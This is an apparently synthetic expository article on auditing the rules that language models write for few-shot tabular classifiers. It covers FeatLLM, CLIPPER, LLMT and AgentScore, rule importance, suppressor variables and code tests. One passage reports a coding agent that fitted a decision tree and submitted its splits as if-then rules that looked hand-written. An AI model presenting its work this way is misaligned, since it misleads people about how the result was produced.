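# Checking the rules a language model writes for a tabular classifier against the meaning of the task

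## How a language model's rules become a tabular classifier

A tabular classifier is a program that assigns each row of a table to one of a fixed set of classes. A row might list a patient's age, blood pressure and so on, and the classes might be "heart disease" and "no heart disease". Developers normally train the classifier on labelled rows, whose correct class is already known. Standard methods such as logistic regression or boosted decision trees do well with thousands of labelled rows, but with only four or eight they mostly fit chance patterns in the sample. In medicine or finance, labels can cost so much that developers have only that many.

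A language model can help when labelled rows are scarce. It can draw on its training text for the fact that heart disease becomes more common with age, and write this as a condition on a column, such as "age is at least 50". A rule is a condition like this, offered as evidence for one class. A small linear model then uses the few labelled rows to set a weight for each rule. Because the rules are readable, a common way to check the classifier is to read those with the largest weights (the top rules, usually three to ten per class) and ask whether they make sense for the task. How much this check can show depends on where the rules come from and how the classifier uses them.

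Han, Yoon and colleagues (2024) introduced FeatLLM, the best-known system of this kind, in *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning*. Earlier methods required sending every new row to the language model to be classified, which took between a third and half a second per row in the paper's timings. FeatLLM uses the language model only to build the classifier, which then scores a row in microseconds.

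### From column names to twenty rules

Heart, one of the tables Han and colleagues use for testing, has 918 patients and eleven columns. The task is to predict whether coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, shows disease, and the patients split 45 to 55 between the two answers. They print a full example with four labelled patients, two for each answer. This is the four-shot setting, where "shots" are the labelled examples available for training.

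The prompt contains the question, a one-line description of each column, and the four patients written out as sentences ("Age is 63. Sex is M." and so on), each with its answer. It then gives instructions for two steps. In Step 1, the language model states how each column tends to relate to the answer, based on general knowledge and common sense. Han and colleagues put this step before the model uses the examples so that it would not pick up chance patterns in irrelevant columns. In Step 2, the model writes ten conditions for each class. The conditions should "make sense", match the examples and follow a fixed format: a category is in a list, or a number is above a value, below a value or within a range.

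In Step 1, the language model, GPT-3.5, linked older age, male sex, higher blood pressure and higher cholesterol to more disease. It gave no direction for the column that records the slope of a segment of the exercise electrocardiogram, and no rule in Step 2 uses that column. Step 2 has one rule per class for each of the other ten columns.

| Column | Rule for "no disease" | Rule for "disease" |
|---|---|---|
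| Age | 40 to 60 | 50 to 70 |
| Sex | female | male |
| Chest pain type | ATA or NAP | ASY or TA |
| Resting blood pressure | below 140 | above 140 |
| Cholesterol | below 200 | above 200 |
| High fasting blood sugar | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) |
| Resting electrocardiogram | normal | ST or LVH (two kinds of abnormality) |
| Maximum heart rate | above 140 | below 150 |
| Angina during exercise | no | yes |
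| Oldpeak (depression of the ST segment) | below 1.0 | above 1.0 |

The chest pain codes stand for atypical angina (ATA), non-anginal pain (NAP), no symptoms (ASY) and typical angina (TA). The two columns of rules are nearly opposites, but a 55-year-old satisfies both age rules, a heart rate of 145 satisfies both heart-rate rules, and a blood pressure of exactly 140 satisfies neither blood-pressure rule. Several thresholds, such as 140 for blood pressure and 200 for cholesterol, are familiar clinical cut-offs and were not fitted to the four patients.

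A second call to the language model turns each class's conditions into a Python function. For every row, the function returns a 1 for each rule the row satisfies and a 0 for each rule it does not. The linear model uses only these ones and zeros, called rule features, and not the original columns or the wording of the rules. An error in the generated code therefore changes the classifier while the readable rule stays the same.

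### Scoring a row

For each class k, the linear model computes a score, the logit:

logit_k = max(w_k, 0) · z_k

Here z_k is the list of rule features for class k, ten ones and zeros in the Heart example, and w_k is a list of ten rule weights, one for each rule. The expression max(w_k, 0) goes through the weights and replaces any negative one with zero. The dot means: multiply each weight by its rule feature and add up the products. So the logit of a class is the sum of the weights of those of its rules that the row satisfies. The softmax function then turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities that add up to one:

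p_k = exp(logit_k) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every class j.

The fourth patient in the prompt is a 55-year-old man with no chest pain symptoms, a blood pressure of 160 and angina during exercise. He satisfies four of the "no disease" rules and eight of the "disease" rules. If every weight were 1, his logits would be 4 and 8, and the softmax would give disease a probability of 0.98, which agrees with his label of "yes". His age counts toward both classes and, with equal weights, cancels out.

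The first patient is 63, his label is "no", and he satisfies five rules on each side, so equal weights give him a probability of exactly 0.5. One of his five "no disease" points comes from the rule "cholesterol below 200", but his recorded cholesterol is 0, which is impossible in a living person and almost certainly stands for a missing measurement. Without that point, his probability of "no disease" would be 0.27.

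Han and colleagues keep each rule's effective weight at or above zero so that a rule written as evidence for a class never lowers that class's score. If a rule is actually evidence against its class, training on the labelled rows can reduce its effective weight to zero but cannot make it negative. The formula has no constant term, so a row that satisfies no rule gets equal probabilities for all classes.

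An optimiser sets the weights by raising the probability of the correct class on the labelled rows, for at most 200 passes. At four shots, the optimiser has so few rows to learn from that a FeatLLM classifier is hardly better than a count of satisfied rules. Han and colleagues compared the two using AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive row above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Counting rules instead of training weights lowered average AUC by 0.014 at four shots and by 0.058 at 32 shots.

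The procedure runs twenty times. Each run samples the language model's output with some randomness, shuffles the order of the examples and, where the table is large, uses only a subset of the columns or rows. Each run yields its own rules, code and weights, and the final prediction is the average of the twenty probabilities. With ten rules per class in each run, there are up to 200 rules per class, many of them variants of one another. The averaging takes place after the softmax, so weights from different runs are never added together, and a weight of 0.8 in one run need not mean the same as 0.8 in another. Using only one run lowered AUC by 0.054 at four shots, more than any other simplification the team tried at that sample size.

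Han and colleagues tested FeatLLM with GPT-3.5 on 13 datasets, and its average AUC rose from 0.757 at four shots to 0.814 at 64. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and those figures are dated, but researchers still used FeatLLM as a baseline in 2026.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the rules come from the model's general knowledge or from the training examples. They took Adult, a table of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and reversed every label in the training examples. They then scored the rules from single runs, without trained weights, against the true labels. At four shots, the AUC would have stayed at 0.84 if the rules came purely from general knowledge, and dropped to about 0.16 if they followed the false examples completely. It averaged 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between trials, and at 64 shots it was 0.56. Some runs apparently relied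 on prior knowledge and others on the examples, with no visible pattern. A reader cannot tell from a rule such as "education above 10 years" which of the two produced it.

### What later systems leave to inspect

Few people would read 200 rules per class, so Han and colleagues published only the three with the largest weights for each class. Several systems from 2026 produce classifiers small enough to read in full.

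Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built CLIPPER, which adds one rule at a time by boosting. After every round the program gives more importance to the training rows that the existing rules get wrong, draws a fresh sample accordingly and has the language model write the next rule from it. Each rule is a short Python function that joins several tests with "and". Its weight comes straight from a formula:

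α = ½ · log((p + ε) / (q + ε))

In this formula, p is the total importance of the positive rows that satisfy the rule, q is the same for the negative rows, and ε is a small constant, 1/(2n) for n training rows, that keeps the fraction finite. In one run on Adult, the language model proposed a rule that covers people who are married, have an education level of 13 or higher (a bachelor's degree), work at least 40 hours a week, and are at least 30 years old. The rule had p = 0.141 and q = 0.016, which gives a weight of about 1.04 with 250 training rows.

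All of CLIPPER's written rules count toward the positive class. A single default term counts toward the negative class for every row, and the sign of the total determines the prediction. Trained on 2,000 rows, the basic version averaged 9.6 rules, though variants with more information in the prompt averaged up to 17 and one fit reached 74. The order of the rules matters when reading them, because the language model writes later rules for the rows that earlier rules handled badly. A late rule can therefore look strange against the whole table and still be useful.

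*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMT, a system that turns the rules into the branching points of a decision tree three or four levels deep. The language model receives the names and types of the columns but no rows, and returns rules, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. A program then builds the tree from the top. At each branching point, it tries the rules with the highest confidence score first and moves to a lower score only if none of them helps to separate the classes. Among rules with the same score, it picks the one that leaves the lowest Gini impurity, which is the chance that two random draws from the same branch have different labels. In a worked example with four patients, two of them diabetic, the rule "body mass index below 30" sends one non-diabetic patient to the left and the other three patients to the right, which lowers the average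 impurity from 0.50 to 0.33.

LLMT then gives the language model each path from the top of the tree to a leaf, and the model returns a probability for every class. If the most probable class scores above 0.7 and differs from the label that the training rows gave the leaf, LLMT changes the label to that class. The finished tree has no rule weights. A reader can inspect the thresholds, their order and the labels at the leaves, but some of those labels may come from the language model and contradict the labelled rows. With only four patients as evidence, the language model's label may well be the better choice, as the relabelling step raised accuracy by 8% on the diabetes table.

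*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) goes furthest in simplifying the classifier. Its system, AgentScore, produces checklists for doctors in which each satisfied rule gives one point and a threshold on the total decides the classification. One checklist uses four rules to predict death among people with cystic fibrosis, and two points mean high risk. Three rules concern FEV1, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the expected value: a fall of at least 15% from the best value in five years, a current value of 50% or less, and a current value of 30% or less. The fourth concerns long courses of intravenous antibiotics.

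The rules have unequal influence even though they carry equal points. Anyone at or below 30% is also at or below 50%, so that one measurement is enough to reach the high-risk threshold. The checklist is short enough for a reader to notice this, which would be hard in a list of 200 rules.

### Four questions about one rule

A reader who finds a rule convincing may feel that other questions about it are settled too, such as whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are the usual source for this distinction. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They credit the terms to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a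 defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They write that a convincing explanation that does not describe how the program made the forecast may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

Recent work still distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that when language models explain their own answers, high plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, contains the same warning about fluent, persuasive explanations.

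For a classifier built from a language model's rules, "faithful" is ambiguous, because two models are involved: the one that wrote the rules and the one that scores the rows. The labelled data can also disagree with both. That makes four separate questions to ask of a rule:

- Is it plausible? A reader who knows the domain finds it convincing, whether or not the classifier works that way.
- Is it faithful to the classifier? It describes correctly what the deployed classifier computes.
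- Is it faithful to the language model? It describes correctly how the language model itself would decide the same cases.
- Is it supported by the data? It points in the direction that labelled rows outside the training sample show.

In a domain check, a person or a model judges whether a rule is plausible given what is known about the task. The result depends on who judges. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis explained in technical terms, where a layperson accepts the explanation but a doctor spots the faulty reasoning. Rules also tend to pass because the methods are designed to produce plausible ones. FeatLLM prompts the model for conditions that make sense, and AgentScore makes a separate language model call solely to reject implausible rules.

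Faithfulness to the classifier is the easiest of the four to check, since anyone with the code and weights can recompute every score, and methods such as Shapley values can measure each column's contribution to a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg still advise against taking any model's "inherent interpretability" on trust. Their advice applies here because the classifier may contain 200 rules per class, so a summary showing three top rules can mislead even when every line in it is accurate.

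In the slides for their conference talk, Han and colleagues also describe their main idea as understanding the "criteria" by which the language model makes predictions. That is a claim that the rules are faithful to the language model, and readable rules are weak evidence for it. For example, Kumar and colleagues gave general-purpose coding agents the same learning tasks as CLIPPER for comparison. An agent named Sol installed standard machine-learning software in 10 of 24 runs. In one of these, it fitted a decision tree to the data and copied out the tree's splits as if-then rules, so the submitted program looked like any other list of hand-written conditions.

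Whether the data support a rule is a separate question from whether the rule is faithful to the classifier or plausible to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg keep correct labels out of tests of faithfulness because an explanation should account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. A rule can therefore describe a classifier perfectly and still be false of the world. A plausible rule also needs support from data. Qiu and colleagues print one of their diabetes trees for readers to inspect, but they do not treat a single medically plausible tree as evidence of clinical validity.

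The chest pain rule from the Heart example shows that these questions can have different answers for the same rule. It counts atypical angina or non-anginal pain as evidence for "no disease". A cardiologist would probably find this plausible, since non-anginal pain is by definition unlike the pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. Suppose that in one of the twenty runs the optimiser pushed the rule's weight to −0.3. The formula replaces that with zero, so the rule affects no prediction in that run, and citing it as a reason for the run's output would be unfaithful to the classifier. It is also doubtful that the rule is faithful to the language model, because in Step 1 of the same response GPT-3.5 named non-anginal pain among the types that may indicate heart disease. At least one of its two statements therefore misdescribes how it would judge such a patient. Three of the four patients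 in the prompt satisfy the rule, and two of those three have no disease. But the language model saw those patients before it wrote the rule, so only other labelled rows can show whether the data support it.

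## Choosing which rules to inspect and what their weights mean

Before asking those questions of a FeatLLM classifier, a reader has to choose which of its 200 rules per class to inspect. Han and colleagues sorted the rules by weight, but a rule's influence on the classifier also depends on how many rows satisfy it and on what the other rules do. After training on four labelled rows, a weight may also have hardly moved from its initial value.

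### Weight and coverage

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced RuleFit, which extracts rules from decision trees and fits a linear model to the resulting ones and zeros. They measure the importance of a rule as

I = |w| × √(s(1 − s))

where w is the rule weight and s is the coverage, the share of rows that satisfy the rule. The square root is the standard deviation of the rule feature, which is how much it varies from row to row. It peaks at 0.5 when half the rows satisfy the rule and drops to zero when all of them do or none do.

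Suppose one rule has a weight of 1.2 and covers 2% of rows, while another has a weight of 0.5 and covers 50%. Their importances are 0.17 and 0.25, so the second rule has more influence despite having less than half the weight. A rule that every row satisfies has an importance of zero whatever its weight, because it adds the same amount to every row's score. FeatLLM's scoring formula has no constant term, so such a rule acts as one and moves all rows toward the rule's class.

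For a single row, Friedman and Popescu measure a rule's importance as |w| × |z − s|, where z is 1 if the row satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The rare rule gets 1.2 × 0.98, or about 1.18, for a row that satisfies it and 0.02 for a row that does not. The common rule gets 0.25 either way. So the rare rule matters little to the classifier in general but dominates the decision for the one patient in fifty who satisfies it. Someone checking one patient's prediction should sort the rules by their single-row importance. Averaging this figure over a group, such as the rows of one class or the rows with the highest predicted risk, gives a rule's importance for that group.

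Friedman and Popescu calculate a rule's coverage on the training rows. This works with thousands of rows but not with four, because coverage can then only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. FeatLLM's training sample is also balanced between the classes, while the full table may not be. In Bank, a table of marketing calls that Han and colleagues use, 12% of clients subscribed to a deposit. If 60% of subscribers and 10% of the others satisfied a rule, its coverage would be 35% in a balanced sample and 16% in the full table. Coverage needs no labels, so it is better to calculate it on a large set of unlabelled rows like those the classifier will score.

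Published coverage figures can also be shares of only part of a table. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes a neural network whose last step is a linear model over learned features, and it attaches a rule to each feature. For one feature on the Adult census table, it reports a coverage of 0.76, which is the share of the 15,294 people who strongly activate the feature that the rule picks out. The RuleFit formula needs the share of the whole table, so it would be wrong to use 0.76 there.

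### Copies and opposites

Two identical rules with weights of 0.4 add 0.8 to the score of any row that satisfies them. Together they have more effect than a single rule at 0.6 with similar coverage, yet both rank below it. Repeating a rule therefore hides its influence from anyone who reads only the top of the list. In FeatLLM, copies within one run tend to end up with equal weights, because they start at the same value and each training row changes them by the same amount. Adding up the weights of identical rules before ranking fixes the problem. Kumar and colleagues merge duplicate rules this way in a version of CLIPPER that extracts values from medical notes.

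In the invented example below, rule D appears twice in one run, with a weight of 0.4 each time.

| Rule | Weight after merging | Coverage | Importance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2% | 0.17 | 15% |
| B | 0.6 | 30% | 0.27 | 24% |
| C | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 22% |
| D (two copies) | 0.8 | 40% | 0.39 | 34% |
| E | 0.3 | 95% | 0.07 | 6% |

Sorting by the original weights puts A, B and C at the top, with 60% of the total importance. Merging first and then sorting by importance puts D, B and C at the top, with 80%.

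Comparing rules by their wording misses many duplicates. "Cholesterol above 200" and "cholesterol at least 201" are the same rule in a table of whole numbers, and rules on two different columns can match the same rows. Comparing the rule features row by row is safer.

In a task with two classes, opposite rules should also be inspected together. In the Heart example, angina during exercise is a rule for "disease", and its absence is a rule for "no disease". If each rule has a weight of 0.3, a change from no angina to angina adds 0.3 to the "disease" score and subtracts 0.3 from the "no disease" score, so the difference between the scores changes by 0.6. If the top rules are listed separately for each class, each list shows only half of this change.

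The same calculation works for copies, opposites and rules that partly overlap. For each row, it adds up what the rules in the group contribute to the gap between the two scores, then takes the standard deviation of that sum across rows. For a single rule, this gives the RuleFit importance. For example, if "age at least 50" covers 60% of rows, "age at least 60" covers 25%, and both are rules for "disease", each with a weight of 0.4, their separate importances are 0.20 and 0.17, and the importance of the pair is 0.32.

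### Combining twenty runs

FeatLLM averages the probabilities from its twenty runs, not their weights, so no single list of weights describes the finished classifier. A simple way to combine the lists is to average each rule's weight over all twenty runs, using zero for any run that lacks the rule. A rule with a weight of 0.3 in 15 runs then gets 0.225, and one with 0.9 in a single run gets 0.045. Sorting by the original weights would put the second rule first, even though 19 of the 20 runs lack it.

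This average only approximates a rule's effect, because equal weights can change the final probability by different amounts. With two classes, adding a small amount d to the score gap in run t changes that run's probability p_t by about p_t(1 − p_t)d. The multiplier is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but only 0.02 when it is 0.98, so one more rule barely changes the probability for a row that the run already classifies with near certainty. If each class has ten rules with weights near 0.1, the gap stays between −1 and 1 and the multiplier between 0.20 and 0.25, so the simple average works well. With more training data, the weights can grow and the approximation gets worse. Removing a rule from every run that contains it and measuring the change in the average probability is then more accurate.

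Even after merging, there may be too many variants to read. RuleFit also calculates an importance for each column by dividing each rule's importance equally among the columns it uses and adding up each column's shares. For example, a rule on body mass index and age with an importance of 0.30 adds 0.15 to each column's total. A reader can use these totals to find the main columns and then read the rules on each one together.

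However the rules are chosen, the report should give the inspected rules' share of total importance. If 200 rules are equally important, three of them make up 1.5% of the total, and a reader who finds all three sensible has learned little about the rest. Explaining a single prediction can also take more than three rules. Elhadri and colleagues report that on Credit-g, a table of loan applicants, an average of 19 of XNNTab's 57 features are active for each decision. On Spambase, a table of emails, the average is about three.

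### What four labelled rows can do to a weight

During training, the optimiser changes the weight of a rule for class k according to its gradient, which is the average over the training rows of

(p_k − y_k) × z

Here p_k is the predicted probability of the class, y_k is 1 if the row belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and z is the rule feature. If no training row satisfies the rule, z is always zero, so the gradient is zero and the weight keeps its starting value.

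All four patients in the Heart prompt that Han and colleagues print are men, so none satisfies the rule "sex is female" for "no disease". If the linear model were trained on those four patients, the weight of this rule would not be based on any data about women. All four satisfy the rule "sex is male", so that rule cannot separate them. A reader who saw either rule on the list might still conclude that the classifier had learned the effect of sex from the patients.

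Rare rules are the most likely to go untested. If a rule covers 2% of rows, there is a 92% chance that none of four randomly drawn rows satisfies it. With 64 rows, the chance is still 27%.

The software library rllm, which has its own version of FeatLLM, starts each rule's weight at 1 divided by the number of rules, or 0.1 for ten rules. Nothing in the training procedure pulls unused weights toward zero. Han and colleagues treat rules with weights below 0.1 as filtered out by training. If their own code also starts weights at 0.1, a rule that no training row satisfies keeps that weight and passes the filter without any evidence for it.

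The library's procedure also keeps weights close to their starting values when labels are few. With four labelled rows and two classes, it trains one model on two of the rows and another on the other two, and tests each on the rows it did not train on. For each model, it keeps the weights from the earliest pass that reaches the best test accuracy, then averages the two models. The optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by about 0.01 on its first pass, however strong the evidence. If both models classify their test rows correctly after one pass, all the final weights lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and the order of the top rules depends on differences of about 0.01.

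With only one labelled row per class, the program may skip training. It first checks whether equal weights already classify the training rows correctly, and stops if they do. Every rule then has the same weight, so any "top three" by weight is arbitrary.

The accuracy figures also suggest that weights carry little information at 4 shots. Counting rules instead of weighting them lowered AUC by 0.014 there, with a standard error of 0.010, so the difference could be chance. The loss was 0.027 at 8 shots, 0.026 at 16, and about twice that at 32 and 64. A ranking by weight therefore deserves more trust at 32 shots than at 4, where the choice of rules matters far more than their weights.

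The cut-off removes some bad rules. Before training, 79% of the rules across the 13 datasets had an AUC above 0.5 when used alone, meaning they did at least slightly better than guessing. Among the rules that passed the cut-off, 91% did. But on Myocardial, a table of heart attack patients, the share rose only from 69% to 74%. About a quarter of the rules that passed on that dataset were no better than guessing, so a weight above 0.1 is weak evidence that the data support a rule.

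### Which top rules come back

To measure how much the rules differ between runs, Han and colleagues applied the rules from two runs to the same table, paired each rule in one set with a rule in the other to maximize the correlations, and averaged those correlations. The average over all pairs of runs was 0.368, where 1 would mean that the two sets picked out the same rows. The spread was wide (0.341), so some rules probably had close matches in other runs while others had none. When the example patients in the prompt stayed in the same order, the correlation rose to 0.531, so part of the variation comes from their order.

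Han and colleagues welcome this variety because averaging different models can correct their individual errors. For someone reading the rules, however, the top three from one run may be missing from the next. It is therefore worth counting how often each rule recurs across the twenty existing runs. The count should be compared with what chance would produce, because if a run has ten rules in random order, each has a 30% chance of being in the top three.

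All twenty runs use the same labelled rows or subsets of them, so a rule may recur only because of which rows happened to be labelled. To test for this, one can draw new samples from the labelled rows, with replacement and within each class, and retrain the weights on each sample. This takes little compute because the rules stay fixed and the language model is not involved. With 64 labelled rows, a few hundred repeats give a useful estimate of which rules stay near the top. With two rows per class, there are only nine distinct samples, which is too few to show much, and only more labels would help.

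Han and colleagues suggest that rules found in many runs are more likely to be accurate. That is plausible, but a language model can also repeat the same misconception in many runs. A recurring rule is worth inspecting whether or not it is true, because it is a stable part of the classifier.

For a FeatLLM classifier with two classes, the selection could go as follows:

1. Calculate every rule feature on a large set of unlabelled rows and record the coverage.
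2. Group copies and opposites, both within and across runs, and calculate the importance of each group.
3. Read the groups from the top until they hold a share of total importance chosen in advance, such as 80%.
4. Add any rule that has the largest single-row importance for some row, so that rare but decisive rules are not missed.
5. Beside each rule, note how many runs contain it and how many labelled rows satisfy it.

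If step 3 produces a list too long to read, this is also worth reporting, because it means no short list represents the classifier well.

### Weights from a formula and equal weights

CLIPPER's formula sets a rule's weight by the ratio of p to q, where p is the total importance of the positive training rows that satisfy the rule and q is the total for the negative ones. The weight therefore measures how purely positive those rows are, and hardly reflects how many there are. In a training set of 250 equally important rows, half of them positive, a rule that covers three positive rows and no negative ones gets a weight of 0.97. A rule that covers 100 positive and 15 negative rows gets 0.93. RuleFit importance reverses this order, giving the first rule 0.11 and the second 0.47.

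Duplicate rules are less of a problem in CLIPPER than in FeatLLM. After accepting a rule with weight α, Kumar and colleagues multiply the importance of the positive rows it covers by e^(−α) and that of the negative rows it covers by e^α. Ignoring the small constant ε, the total importance of each group, p and q, then becomes √(pq) before rescaling. If the language model immediately proposed the same rule again, p and q would be equal and the rule's weight would be zero. A CLIPPER weight therefore describes what a rule added to the rules already in the list, so the same rule could have a different weight in a different position.

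When all rules count equally, as in AgentScore's checklists, their weights can't be used to rank them. The importance formula then depends only on coverage and ranks rules higher the closer their coverage is to 50%. With four or five rules, it makes sense to read them all.

### Why a weight is not a rule's separate effect

A linear model sets all its weights together, so each weight reflects what a rule adds once the others are present. Friedman and Popescu likewise note that their importance measure may not reflect how useful a rule would be without the others. A rule can even get a large weight when it has no relation to the answer by itself. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor because it cancels irrelevant variation in another variable.

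*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model can use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is high for their age. The table below illustrates this with invented data for 400 patients.

| Age | Blood pressure | Patients | With disease |
|---|---|---|---|
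| Under 60 | above 140 | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| Under 60 | 140 or below | 120 | 40 (33%) |
| 60 or over | above 140 | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| 60 or over | 140 or below | 50 | 10 (20%) |

In each age group, 100 of 200 patients have the disease, so age alone does not help predict it. But among patients with similar blood pressure, the older ones are less likely to have it, because a high reading is more often normal for them. FeatLLM's scoring formula reproduces all four percentages with three rules. "Blood pressure above 140" has a weight of 1.10 for "disease". "Blood pressure 140 or below" and "age at least 60" each have a weight of 0.69 for "no disease".

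A doctor would probably reject "age at least 60" as evidence against disease, and it is wrong as a statement about age and disease. But the classifier uses the rule, and its predictions would be worse without it. RuleFit importance does not remove the problem, because the age rule has an importance of 0.35. The problem may be less common with FeatLLM than with methods that search the data for rules, because FeatLLM's prompt asks for conditions that make sense. It can still occur, because part of a sensible rule's weight can also be a correction for another column.

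The suppressor can even have the larger weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed a case with two measurements of brain activity. The first had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second had almost none (0.04). The best linear classifier reached a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

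As a correction for linear models, they proposed calculating the covariance between each input and the model's output, which measures whether the two rise and fall together across rows. In the blood pressure example, the average predicted probability of disease is 50% in both age groups, so the covariance between the age rule and that probability is exactly zero. The method is still used in brain imaging. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to predictions of behaviour and averages the results over 40 splits of the data. The method also suits FeatLLM, because the covariance can be calculated from the final averaged probability without combining weights from twenty runs.

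Replacing weights with another common measure of importance may not solve the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when a column's values are shuffled, can also credit a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the same problem in other common explanation methods.

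The covariance, by contrast, can be large for a rule with a weight of zero, simply because that rule overlaps with rules the classifier does use. The RuleFit importance is therefore the better guide to which rules drive the predictions. The covariance helps to interpret those rules. A rule with high importance but a covariance near zero probably corrects for another rule, and the two should be interpreted together.

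## Judging a rule against its code and the domain

Each chosen rule needs a test of its code and then a domain check. The code comes first because the classifier never uses the written condition, and raters waste their time debating a condition that the program does not compute. A workable order is:

1. Run the code for each rule on test rows with known correct results.
2. Show the raters the condition without its class or weight. Have them write down which way they expect it to point, why, and what threshold they would defend.
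3. Show them the class, with some deliberately false versions mixed in, and have them accept or reject each rule.
4. Calculate how far the raters agree and how many false versions they caught.
5. Compare their expectations with labelled rows outside the training sample, if there are enough of them.
6. Investigate each disagreement before deciding whether the rater, the rule or the data is wrong.

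### Testing the code

FeatLLM has a language model translate its rules into Python, and the translation can fail. Han and colleagues recorded the failure rate with GPT-3.5 on each of their 13 tables. It averaged about 14% but varied widely, as these eight tables show.

| Table | Category columns | Number columns | Code that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES (health survey) | 1 | 7 | 0% |
| Car (ratings of cars) | 5 | 1 | 2% |
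| Heart | 4 | 7 | 3% |
| Myocardial | 94 | 17 | 13% |
| Adult | 7 | 7 | 15% |
| Bank | 8 | 8 | 35% |
| Sequence-type (kinds of number sequence) | 0 | 5 | 35% |
| Credit-g | 12 | 8 | 40% |

Han and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to GPT-3.5's mistakes with category columns in pandas, the Python library that holds the table. This explanation fits Bank and Credit-g but not Sequence-type or Car. Sequence-type has no category columns and fails as often as Bank, while Car has almost only category columns and rarely fails. The rules for Sequence-type are equations relating several numbers, which are probably harder to translate than a single comparison.

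A developer who responds to a crash by requesting a new set of rules will end up with fewer rules that are hard to translate. Requesting a new translation of the same rules avoids this.

These percentages count only code that fails to run. Code can also run but compute something other than the stated rule. This needs a separate test because it produces no error message. Current models write simple pandas code far more reliably than GPT-3.5, so crashes are now the smaller problem.

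The function that Han and colleagues print for Heart shows how a silent error could arise. It names each rule feature after the column the rule tests, so the result for "age 40 to 60" goes into a column called Age. This works because the ten rules test ten different columns. If two rules tested age, the second result would overwrite the first, and the function would return nine rule features for ten rules. Anyone who then matched weights to rules by position would pair some of them wrongly. Counting the returned columns would reveal that one is missing.

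Other silent errors show up only with particular inputs, so it helps to write a few artificial rows for each rule.

| Rule | Test input | Correct result | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 140 | 139, 140, 141 | 1, 0, 0 | "below" coded as "at most" |
| Age 40 to 60 | 39, 40, 60, 61 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | ends left out of the range |
| Sex is female | "F", "Female", "F" plus a space | 1 each time, or an error | unfamiliar spellings treated as not female |
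| High fasting blood sugar is 0 | the number 0, the text "0" | 1 each time, or an error | text that never equals a number |
| Cholesterol below 200 | 5.2 | an error | a table in different units |
| Any rule | an empty cell | the result chosen in advance | a missing value treated as evidence |

The units test matters because code can run normally even when a rule assumes the wrong units. The Heart prompt gives cholesterol in "mm/dl", almost certainly a slip for mg/dl. Many countries measure it in mmol/L, where 200 mg/dl is about 5.2. In a table from one of those countries, every patient would satisfy "cholesterol below 200".

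A written rule rarely covers missing values, so the developer has to decide how to handle them. In Python, "below 140" is false for a missing number, so the rule feature is 0. But a condition such as "chest pain type is not ASY" is true for a missing value, so the patient gets a 1 even though nobody recorded the chest pain type. Han and colleagues compared three values for the rule feature in such cases. With 15% of values missing, average AUC fell by 0.018 using 0, by 0.017 using 0.5, and by 0.014 using an estimate based on the row's other rule features. These differences are too small to settle the choice, so a developer can reasonably pick the policy that is easiest to explain.

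AgentScore, which builds checklists for doctors, counts a rule as unsatisfied when its input is missing and can't be reliably estimated. Every satisfied rule in these checklists adds to a patient's risk score, so a patient with missing tests gets a lower score. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe this as conservative, but it is conservative only where underestimating risk is safer than overestimating it.

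Some of AgentScore's rules also use relative thresholds, such as "creatinine in the top quarter of patients" (creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function). The developers convert these to fixed numbers before use. A reader should check the fixed number, because the top quarter begins at different values in different hospitals.

Rules in FeatLLM's fixed format can be tested more thoroughly with a short program that computes each condition directly from its wording and compares the result with the generated code's output on every unlabelled row. A single mismatch is enough to send the rule back. Coverage of exactly 0% or 100% is also worth investigating, because it often comes from a misspelled category or the wrong unit.

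### Recording what the rater expects

Someone who reads "maximum heart rate above 140 is evidence of no disease" can easily think of a reason for it, but might also have found a reason for the opposite. Writing down the expected class before seeing the rule's class makes this rationalising visible.

The record sheet below uses that rule from the Heart example. A programmer fills in the first three lines. Each rater then fills in the next seven alone, and the organiser reveals the class only when those are complete.

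| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Maximum heart rate above 140 |
| Code | 1 if x > 140, otherwise 0 |
| Test results | 140 gives 0, 141 gives 1, missing gives 0: passed |
| What the column measures | Highest heart rate during an exercise test, in beats per minute |
| When staff record it | During the test, normally before angiography |
| Coding to check | Entries for patients who could not exercise |
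| Expected direction | Less disease than among all patients |
| Reason | A diseased heart often cannot reach a high rate, though age and some heart drugs also lower it |
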